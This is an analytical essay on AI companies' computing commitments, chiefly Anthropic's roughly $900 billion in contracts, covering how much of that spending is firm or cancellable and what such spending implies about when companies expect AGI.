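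The lease totals are probably less flexible than the long lease terms suggest. Tenants generally leave renewals they can refuse out of the totals in their footnotes, as Meta does at Hyperion, so those totals should already exclude most optional years. Meta's total grew by about $77 billion, or 27.5 percent, in one quarter. The 18-to-20-year leases it signed in July would explain most of the increase.

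A commitment is more usefully called firm if the supplier only has to deliver as agreed, and conditional if the supplier still lacks the money, site or permits to do so. If every commitment that depends on delivery counted as conditional, almost all of them would. A tenant may still be able to get out of a lease if the landlord never delivers, and Alphabet notes that all its future payments depend on suppliers meeting their obligations.

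### Why the totals overlap

Adding up the figures that different companies publish would count the same computing several times. Amazon's backlog, the cloud revenue it has under contract, was about $578 billion at the end of September. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment equals about 19 percent of that. Amazon leases buildings and orders equipment to supply Anthropic and its other customers, and those contracts appear among Amazon's own commitments. One data center can therefore appear in Anthropic's commitments, Amazon's backlog and Amazon's leases.

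The overlap also distorts any estimate of flexibility. Suppose a lab agrees to pay a cloud company $60 billion for computing from a one-gigawatt site. The cloud company orders $29 billion of chips and agrees to pay a developer $20 billion in rent. The developer agrees to pay contractors $15 billion to put up the building. The four contracts add up to $124 billion, but only $44 billion of that pays for chips and construction.

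If the lab can leave on short notice, 48 percent of the $124 billion appears flexible. But the chips and the building still cost $44 billion, and if the lab leaves, the cloud company and the developer have to find another customer or take the loss.

SpaceX took on this kind of risk in a contract with Google. Google had committed to pay at most about $5.5 billion for six months, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. It owed nothing until SpaceX had 110,000 chips ready for it. So SpaceX had to provide chips that last for years in return for six months of guaranteed income.

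Outsiders can't fully remove the overlap, because they often can't match the two sides of a contract. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November 10 prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and landlords filed in 2026. Only four of 18 relationships were named on both sides. The cloud company Akamai, for example, reports a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

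### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's prospectus has enough information to fill in all four classes for one buyer, at least roughly. The table uses the November 2 version, which, as Rijo notes, includes contracts signed after September 30.

| Class | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spent on computing and infrastructure, January to September 2026 | About $19 billion |
| Commitments that Anthropic does not list as conditional or terminable | $681.6 billion |
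| Conditional or terminable commitments | $213.8 billion |
| Under negotiation | A second Nscale contract of about $45 billion, among others |

Another $150 to $175 billion does not fit neatly into any class. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that these are estimated payments under agreements with no fixed value, and that Anthropic leaves them out of the $895.4 billion. Most of this money is for the later TPU purchases.

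In the November 10 version, Anthropic's total commitments rose to $900.9 billion. The company expects about half of that, $451.6 billion, to fall due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

### Where do the SpaceX agreements belong?

Anthropic describes the $213.8 billion as arrangements with "exercisable termination rights" or with conditions that must be met before they start. The SpaceX agreements don't seem to fit this description, because their initial periods had not ended when Anthropic filed the prospectus, so neither company could use its exit right.

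The payment dates are stronger evidence. Cape Fear Advisors reports that in the year to September 30, 2027, Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion. Both SpaceX agreements could be over by the end of May 2027. If Anthropic keeps them, it will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from June to September, a total of $12.4 billion. That is nearly three times the $4.3 billion, so the conditional class can't include these payments if Anthropic expects to make them.

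The $895.4 billion may not include the full SpaceX agreements. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion of this to longer-term commitments such as those with Google and Amazon. Subtracting that and the $4.3 billion of conditional payments leaves $19.7 billion. This is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it left as soon as it could, and well below the $31 billion it would pay from December to September if it stayed. Anthropic may have counted only the months it would have to pay for even if it left, though this depends on how Cape Fear Advisors divided the payments.

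The SpaceX agreements could cost $120.5 billion, of which about $100 billion would fall after the earliest exit dates. The flexible share of spending depends on whether that $100 billion is counted as committed or flexible.

| Assumption about the cancellable SpaceX payments | Conditional or terminable | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the $213.8 billion | $214 billion | $895 billion | 24% |
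| Outside the $213.8 billion, but inside the total | $314 billion | $895 billion | 35% |
| Outside both | $314 billion | $995 billion | 32% |

The first row conflicts with the payment dates, so a share of 32 to 35 percent is more likely.

An earlier draft of the prospectus provides a rough check. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, and that about 80 percent of this was non-cancelable or due regardless of use. The story, which KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, lists up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business and more than $20 billion for AMD. Those two make up the other 20 percent, so this estimate did treat SpaceX as flexible. It left out Nscale and Lambda, which Parekh puts at a combined maximum of $86 billion. Including them would raise the flexible share to about 32 percent.

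### How much could Anthropic choose not to spend?

The 32 to 35 percent share includes every contract that could still end early, but Anthropic does not control most of the events that would end them. Its Nscale contract, worth up to $44.6 billion, ends early if Nscale can't raise the money or fails to meet other conditions. The $34.9 billion Lambda commitment was similar until Lambda missed its deadline, which gave Anthropic a right to cancel. Anthropic does not say how much of the remaining conditional commitments, about $134 billion, it could cancel at will and how much depends on suppliers.

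The earlier Nscale example used an invented 30 percent chance that the supplier would fail to raise the money if Anthropic no longer wanted the computing capacity. The second row below applies the same figure to everything in the conditional class except Lambda.

| What counts as flexible | Amount | Share of $895.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX from 2027, and Lambda | $135 billion | 15% |
| The same, plus 30 percent of the rest of the conditional class | $189 billion | 21% |
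| SpaceX and the whole conditional class | $314 billion | 35% |
| The same, plus resale of half the firm capacity at 20 cents on the dollar | $372 billion | 42% |
| The same, plus resale of half the firm capacity at 50 cents on the dollar | $459 billion | 51% |

If the $895.4 billion excludes the cancellable SpaceX payments, each share falls by about a tenth, from 15 percent to 14 and from 35 percent to 32.

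The first row is the best estimate of the spending Anthropic can clearly drop by its own decision. The true figure is higher if Anthropic controls an exit right for any of the unexplained $134 billion. If it controls exit rights for all of it, Anthropic could drop about 30 percent of the total.

How much of the conditional spending goes ahead may depend more on lenders than on Anthropic. At full delivery, Anthropic's yearly payments to Nscale would be about 23 times Nscale's present revenue, so Nscale has to borrow against revenue it doesn't yet have. Cape Fear Advisors found that financing for such companies was still available in October but had become more expensive. The data-center operator Firmus withdrew a planned $5 billion share listing that month, and SB Energy had reportedly postponed its own. Nscale raised $3.36 billion by selling convertible notes, which are debt that can convert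 into shares.

Resale makes the largest difference in the table and is also the least certain part. The last two rows assume Anthropic can resell only half of its firm capacity. The cloud minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up $276.2 billion of the $581 billion that remains firm, and a cloud company has little reason to let a customer compete with it by reselling its computing. Leased chips and buildings may be easier to pass on. As at Hyperion, the resale price would be much lower if demand for AI had fallen everywhere, and even 20 cents on the dollar might be optimistic.

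Resale also leaves Anthropic responsible for the original contract, so it would still have to pay its supplier if the new user stopped paying. This makes resale a less secure way to limit spending than not committing to it in the first place.

Several unpublished facts would narrow the range:

- how much of the $213.8 billion Anthropic could cancel without a supplier's failure, and at what cost
- whether the $895.4 billion includes SpaceX payments after the earliest exit dates
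- which firm contracts allow Anthropic to sublet or resell, and on what terms
- which contracts make up the hyperscalers' backlogs, and how many of those customers can leave

None of these shares applies to the industry as a whole. Anthropic rents nearly all its computing, some of it from suppliers that have not yet built it, so conditions and exit rights are common in its contracts. Alphabet buys much of its equipment, so its flexibility depends more on slowing new orders and finding other uses for what it owns. A neocloud may have less flexibility than either if it has borrowed to buy chips for a customer that can leave.

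### When the payments fall due

Little of Anthropic's flexible spending is due soon. Only 6 percent of the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 is conditional. Leaving SpaceX at the first opportunity would save at least another $12.4 billion by the end of that month, but most of the other conditional payments would come later, after suppliers have built the data centers.

The commitments are also worth less today than their stated total because many of the payments are due late. Anthropic expects to pay about $449 billion of the $900.9 billion between 2031 and 2045. If it paid this in equal yearly amounts, the present value at a discount rate of 10 percent a year would be about $156 billion, roughly a third of the $449 billion. Anthropic will still owe each payment in full when it comes due.

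A company can also protect itself by committing to less spending up front. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. A buyer that commits only to what it would need in a bad year has less use for a right to cancel. But Amodei said this before Anthropic signed its current agreements with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, so his statement does not show that Anthropic could pay for all its current commitments in a bad year.

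At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Together, these would cover about two years of payments at the 2026–27 rate, but the payments rise after that.

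## What does the spending reveal about expected AGI dates?

The companies buying AI computing have committed so much money that their income from AI must keep growing quickly. Some observers conclude that these companies must expect AGI soon. Others see the spending as insurance against AGI arriving early, or as a response to ordinary demand for AI services. Each reading fits part of the evidence, because a purchase shows only the lowest chance of AGI at which it would make sense. That minimum can be close to zero, depending on what the equipment would earn without AGI.

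### Could anything short of AGI pay for it?

When Cahn wrote in 2025, companies were discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of new data centers, which would cost $5 to $12.5 trillion at Jensen Huang's later figure of $50 billion a gigawatt. ChatGPT was then earning a little over $12 billion a year and Anthropic a little over $5 billion, so Cahn concluded that only AGI could close the gap between spending and revenue. Cahn didn't apply this to every buyer, since Microsoft and Amazon seemed to be concentrating on selling existing AI, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were "going all in".

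The argument has weakened since then. Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 100 to 250 gigawatts were also proposals, not signed contracts.

Cahn also thought the probability of AGI implied by data-center spending was diverging from the probability scientists assigned to it. Spending was rising while several well-known researchers were pushing back their expected dates for AGI. If Cahn was right, spending was a poor guide to what those researchers believed, though the executives who approved it may have disagreed with them.

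The LessWrong essay that treats the spending as a bet on AGI reaches a similar conclusion with more arithmetic:

1. Five hyperscalers will have bought about $2.5 trillion of equipment between 2024 and 2027, of which about $1.7 trillion will remain after wear and obsolescence.
2. If the equipment loses 25 percent of its value a year and investors want a 15 percent return, it must earn about $670 billion a year before depreciation.
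3. If the hyperscalers keep a third of what AI saves its users in salaries, AI must save those users about $2 trillion a year.
4. US workers whose jobs AI could assist earn about $8.5 trillion, so their productivity would have to rise by about 24 percent.

The essay argues that OpenAI and Anthropic might risk their existence for a chance at AGI, but that the hyperscalers' finance departments would not. Those departments can do the same arithmetic and have approved the spending, so they probably believe AGI is coming soon.

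This is a good reason to think the hyperscalers expect a great deal from AI. But a 24 percent gain is far less than AGI would bring, since AGI could do most of the work itself. The calculation also counts only American workers. Dwarkesh Patel says in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026) that people worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year, and $2 trillion is about 4 percent of that. And a company like Meta can earn its return by selling more advertising, without cutting anyone's labor costs.

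### What an economic model infers from the spending

The essay took its spending figures from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, in which Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask what managers must believe for the investment to break even. In their model, the best amount of equipment to own rises in proportion to AI's productivity.

The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Suppose productivity then rises by a factor G. The companies expand their equipment to G times the old amount, and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years. Total spending for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which gives

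G = (2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.7.

About 44 percent of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027, a year for which no company had given official guidance. If 2027 spending only matched the 2026 forecast, G would be 2.4.

The result measures how much more productive managers think AI has already become, not when they expect AGI. Wachter and Wachter calculate that if AI's productivity doesn't jump again, AI would add a total of about 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. That is far more than many economists expect, but it doesn't require AGI. Their scenarios with one or two further jumps produce up to 58 points of growth. They assume a 50 percent yearly chance of each jump to represent maximum uncertainty, and do not infer it from the spending.

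Spending doesn't show whether managers are responding to progress that has happened or to progress they expect. In the same model, a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in productivity in the coming year would raise the best amount of equipment by about 78 percent. A company that had seen productivity rise only 1.5-fold, but saw a 50 percent chance of that jump, would therefore want as much equipment as one that had seen a 2.7-fold rise and expected nothing more.

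Wachter and Wachter also apply the formula to each company separately.

| Company | Productivity jump implied by its spending |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 6.1-fold |
| Microsoft | 3.6-fold |
| Alphabet | 3.1-fold |
| Meta | 2.5-fold |
| Amazon | 2.0-fold |

Microsoft ranks above Meta in spending growth, even though Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was building for superintelligence and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, had dismissed AGI milestones. The ranking partly reflects different starting points and accounting, since Oracle spent very little in 2022 and Microsoft counts some leases that others leave out. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the companies that believe most in AGI increase their spending most.

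Managers may also be wrong, or may invest for reasons the model leaves out. Wachter and Wachter mention collective overoptimism, and races in which each company builds as though it will win most of the market. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* similarly points out that what companies must believe for their spending to be rational need not be true. Overoptimism or a race would make 2.7 too high an estimate of real productivity, and a race would also make it too high an estimate of what managers believe.

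### How likely must AGI be before a company builds?

This example, with invented amounts in billions of dollars, shows what an outsider can infer from one purchase. Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives while the project can still profit from it.

- **Build now.** This costs 50 and returns 100 if AGI comes, or 30 if it doesn't. The 30 is the reuse value. The average gain is 100p + 30(1 − p) − 50 = 70p − 20.
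- **Reserve a site.** This costs 2. If AGI comes, the company builds for another 48 and receives 85, which is less than 100 because it starts late. If AGI doesn't come, it builds nothing. The average gain is (85 − 48)p − 2 = 37p − 2.

The company does nothing if p is below 5.4 percent, reserves a site if p is between 5.4 and 54.5 percent, and builds now if p is higher. If the reuse value is 45 instead of 30, the average gain from building now becomes 55p − 5, and the company builds now if p exceeds 16.7 percent.

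| Chance of AGI (p) | Reserve a site | Build now, reuse value 30 | Build now, reuse value 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.2 | −16.5 | −2.3 |
| 20% | 5.4 | −6.0 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 12.8 | 8.0 | 17.0 |
| 60% | 20.2 | 22.0 | 28.0 |

An outsider who sees the company build can therefore conclude that p is at least 54.5 percent in one case and 16.7 percent in the other. If ordinary customers would pay the full 50 for the finished project, the company would build even if it were certain that AGI was not coming, so an outsider could infer no minimum for p. Competition also lowers the minimum. If rivals would take so many customers that building late returned only 60, the company would build now if p were at least 31 percent, instead of 54.5.

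The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a purchase indicates that a company holds one belief rather than another. It is the chance that a company with the first belief would make the purchase, divided by the chance that a company with the second would. If one company thinks AGI has a 60 percent chance and another thinks it has a 20 percent chance, both build now when the reuse value is 45. The ratio is then 1, so the purchase doesn't help an outsider tell which belief a company holds.

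An outsider usually doesn't know the reuse value. Suppose 30 and 45 seem equally likely. The 60 percent company builds in both cases and the 20 percent company only if the value is 45, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. An outsider who began with even odds should now think the buyer is twice as likely to hold the 60 percent belief as the 20 percent belief. If the outsider were 80 percent sure that the reuse value was 45, the ratio would fall to 1.25. A company that gave AGI a 5 percent chance would not build in either case, so the purchase is much stronger evidence against very low beliefs than for high ones.

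### From a probability to a date

Even an exact value of p would not give a date, because p covers the project's whole useful life, which may be about five years for chips and 20 or more for a building. The table shows what each minimum would mean if the company thought that, from the end of 2026, AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, provided it had not already arrived.

| Minimum chance of AGI | Useful life of the project | Even chance of AGI by about |
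|---|---|---|
| 54.5% | 5 years | 2031 |
| 54.5% | 20 years | 2044 |
| 16.7% | 5 years | 2046 |
| 16.7% | 20 years | 2103 |

A company that expects AGI within five years could thus build the same data center as one that thinks AGI will probably not arrive this century. Buying chips is better evidence that a company expects AGI soon, because chips have less time than buildings to pay for themselves. But chips also earn money from ordinary customers, so this inference also depends on their reuse value.

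The average expected date can be misleading as well. Suppose one company is certain that AGI will arrive in 2040. Another sees a 20 percent chance of 2029 and an 80 percent chance of late 2042. The average for the second company is also 2040:

0.2 × 2029 + 0.8 × 2042.75 = 2040.

Both are offered a site where a data center could open in 2030 and run its first chips until about 2035. For the first company, p is zero, and reserving the site would waste 2 billion dollars. For the second, p is 20 percent, and reserving the site is worth 5.4 billion dollars on average. The second company reserves it because its beliefs are spread out. A third company that was certain AGI would arrive in 2036 would have an earlier average date than the second, but would still have no use for the site.

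Real forecasts have this kind of spread. Wachter and Wachter cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, that estimated a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 and a 10 percent chance by 2027. In the example, 10 percent is enough to justify reserving a site. They also cite the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median date for AGI, as of March 2026, was about 2028. The two forecasts use different definitions and their medians are almost 20 years apart, but a company that held either view could sensibly have reserved land and power.

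### Zuckerberg and the insurance reading

Zuckerberg has given the clearest public account of spending as insurance. In September 2025, he said it would be "very unfortunate" for Meta to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that building too slowly was the greater risk, because superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms human intelligence, might arrive in three years when the company had planned for five (Fortune, 2025).

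A company might build early as insurance even if it thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon. If building early would lose $200 billion when superintelligence came late, then at a 20 percent chance of early arrival, being ready would have to be worth at least $800 billion to justify the investment. At a 5 percent chance, it would have to be worth $3.8 trillion. So even spending on insurance implies that the company assigns some minimum probability to early arrival, and if that probability is low, the company must expect a very large payoff.

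Zuckerberg gave more detail the next month, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more, and did not choose among them. He wanted to build early so that Meta would be ready for "the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence took longer, he said, Meta would use the extra computing to improve its advertising and its recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, and could also sell computing to other companies. At worst, it would take some loss and depreciation, and build more slowly until it needed all the capacity it had.

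In the example's terms, Zuckerberg was claiming a high reuse value. If he is right, Meta should build even if it thinks early superintelligence is fairly unlikely, and we can infer little from its spending about when he expects it. But he was speaking to investors worried about waste, which gave him a reason to stress the reuse value, so his claim should be checked against what has happened since.

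One piece of evidence supports him. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (July 2026), he reported many offers for Meta's computing at a significant premium over what Meta had paid. If Meta could count on such prices without superintelligence, the reuse value would exceed the cost, and that alone could justify building. But the offers came during a shortage, so they are weak evidence of what Meta could earn if every company had overbuilt.

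Meta's core business has so far not grown fast enough to absorb the cost of its investments without a large drop in profit. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 26 percent from a year earlier, but its costs rose 68 percent and its operating income fell 37 percent, to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). Legal settlements contributed to the fall, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Some of the new equipment has also had little time to earn anything, and Zuckerberg said that the investments were paying off.

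Meta also treats near and distant years differently. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in July that the company wanted as much capacity as it could get in 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and later, she said, it was preparing buildings and networks but would decide on servers once its needs were clearer. This resembles reserving a site, on a much larger scale. The plan doesn't show that Meta doubts superintelligence will arrive by 2028, since the company still has time to order chips for that year.

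### How far ordinary demand can explain the spending

Meta's stated reasons for its spending in the nearer years have little to do with superintelligence. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said the company kept building what it considered an aggressive amount of computing capacity and then finding profitable uses for more. Li said in July 2026 that Meta could offer valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", though frontier models would open new markets.

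AI labs have seen even faster growth. Dario Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 or $10 billion in 2025. A company growing that fast would want far more computing whether or not it expected AGI.

The demand reading has its own difficulty, because it depends on much more growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year, about a tenth of the $670 billion that the hyperscalers' equipment would have to earn, and Anthropic must still pay its costs from that revenue. Although other companies sell AI too, and the hyperscalers use much of their equipment themselves, demand would still have to keep rising very quickly for several more years.

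At that point, the interpretations of the spending start to overlap. AI that saved its users $2 trillion a year would be doing a large amount of intellectual work, and people might disagree about whether to call it AGI. A manager could forecast the revenue from such AI by extending a sales chart, so the spending would look the same whether or not the manager expected AGI.

### Why Amodei limited his purchases

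Amodei, by contrast, was limiting how much computing Anthropic bought even though he thought powerful AI might arrive soon. In February 2026 he told Patel that he was 90 percent confident of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch that it would take only one or two. He meant AI that can do digital work as people do and is at least as capable intellectually as Nobel Prize winners. Patel asked how he could believe this and still limit his purchases, since computing that could run such a system would be worth trillions.

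Amodei answered that he was much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. It might take one or two years after the technology arrived, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Anthropic had to order computing a year or two ahead. Its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, so it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it grew tenfold each year, but only $250 billion if it grew fivefold. If Anthropic had ordered $1 trillion a year of computing, it would go bankrupt with $250 billion in revenue, and Amodei thought even $800 billion would not be enough to prevent that.

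The earlier example assumed that a company cares only about the average result. Suppose instead that it would go bankrupt if it lost more than 15 billion dollars. Building now loses 20 billion if AGI doesn't come, so the company can only reserve a site, even if it thinks AGI is 90 percent likely. An outsider who saw the reservation and concluded that the company put the chance of AGI below 54.5 percent would be badly wrong. A decision not to build puts an upper limit on how likely the company thinks AGI is only if the company could have afforded to build.

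Ranking companies by their spending would also have placed Amodei among the doubters. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compares Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on US data centers, announced in November 2025, with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone. Alphabet was planning to spend up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Unlike Anthropic, those companies had other businesses that could cover the losses from a mistake.

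Patel was not fully persuaded, and suggested that Anthropic's purchases would suit someone who thought trillions in value were still ten years away. Amodei rejected that view and said it was hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions in revenue before 2030. But, as Patel suggested, the purchases fitted much later dates as well as Amodei's, and only Amodei's statements showed which he expected. Amodei's restraint in buying does show that he was not confident enough of $1 trillion in revenue by the end of 2027 to stake the company on it.

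Amodei also complained that some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and were making huge deals because they sounded impressive. He competes with them, so he is not a neutral source. But if he is right about any of them, their spending doesn't reveal a calculated belief about AGI.

### Why did Anthropic then commit so much more?

By November, nine months after that interview, Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion. The $50 billion plan is a poor baseline because it covered only data centers in the United States and left out Anthropic's contracts with cloud companies. Still, these were enormous obligations for a company that had explained its caution in February, so either its circumstances or its beliefs had changed.

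Anthropic's circumstances had certainly changed. Revenue growing tenfold a year from $10 billion would have reached an annual rate of about $42 billion by the middle of the third quarter. Anthropic's had reached $68 billion, ahead of a trend that Amodei had expected to slow and had refused to rely on. Its cash reserves also let it survive a larger mistake. By Amodei's reasoning, both changes justify buying more, even if his expected date for powerful AI had not changed.

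The payment schedule supports the same conclusion. Anthropic expects to pay about $70 billion in the year to September 2027, roughly its current annual revenue. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. If Anthropic kept spending 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, as it did in the third quarter, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to support them, three times what it has now. It would reach that in three more quarters if revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as it did between the second and the third, but it could also reach it in three years with much slower growth. Anthropic will no doubt sign more contracts, but those it has signed do not depend on the trillions that Amodei expects for the industry.

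Changed beliefs about the technology are a weaker explanation, because Amodei's hunch in February was already 2026 or 2027, which left little room for an earlier date. He may well have changed his view of how quickly revenue follows capability, since customers had adopted Anthropic's products faster than he had planned for, but that is a belief about demand. Anthropic's own explanation, that computing is scarce and that it had underestimated its needs before, is also about demand. Only the company's internal forecasts from both dates could rule out a change in its view of AGI.

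### What long commitments are evidence of

An unconditional promise to pay for ten years is still much stronger evidence of a company's expectations than a speech. Anthropic can clearly cancel only about 15 percent of its commitments on its own, and a company that expected demand for AI to collapse would not take on commitments like that. Long contracts cost less per year than short ones, but the lower price would not help a company that didn't need the computing.

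These commitments are therefore strong evidence that the buyers expect high demand, but it is unclear how strongly they indicate that the buyers expect AGI. If an outsider thinks a company would sign a ten-year contract 80 percent of the time when it expects strong demand and 10 percent of the time when it expects weak demand, the likelihood ratio is 8. If the outsider initially thought the two expectations were equally likely, the contract raises the chance that the company expects strong demand from 50 to 89 percent.

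Now suppose that 50 percent of companies expecting strong demand also expect AGI by 2030, as do 30 percent of those expecting weak demand. Seeing the contract would then raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that the company expects AGI by 2030 from 40 to 48 percent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. These percentages are invented, but the ratio for AGI will be much smaller than the ratio for demand whenever many companies expect one without the other.

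There are good reasons to expect demand for computing even without AGI. Companies already pay for better advertising, programming tools and customer service, all of which can use a great deal of computing while people continue to do most intellectual work.

A company can also expect AGI without expecting to profit from owning computing. AGI might need fewer chips than the company had bought, or run best on newer ones. Revenue might lag AGI by several years, as Amodei feared. Competitors might drive prices down. The LessWrong essay points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about a twentieth as much as the leading models and are about eight months behind them. It compares the hyperscalers to investors in fiber-optic cables in the 1990s, who lost their money even though they were right about the internet.

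The length of a contract is weak evidence of when the buyer expects AGI. Some of Anthropic's arrangements run for 20 years, and a buyer who signs one must expect to need the capacity, or to find someone else who does, well into the 2040s. Steady growth in ordinary business would justify that expectation. Someone convinced that AGI would transform the economy by 2028 would be less sure than most people what a data center will be worth in 2045, and might sign only because the landlord's lenders insisted on 20 years of rent.
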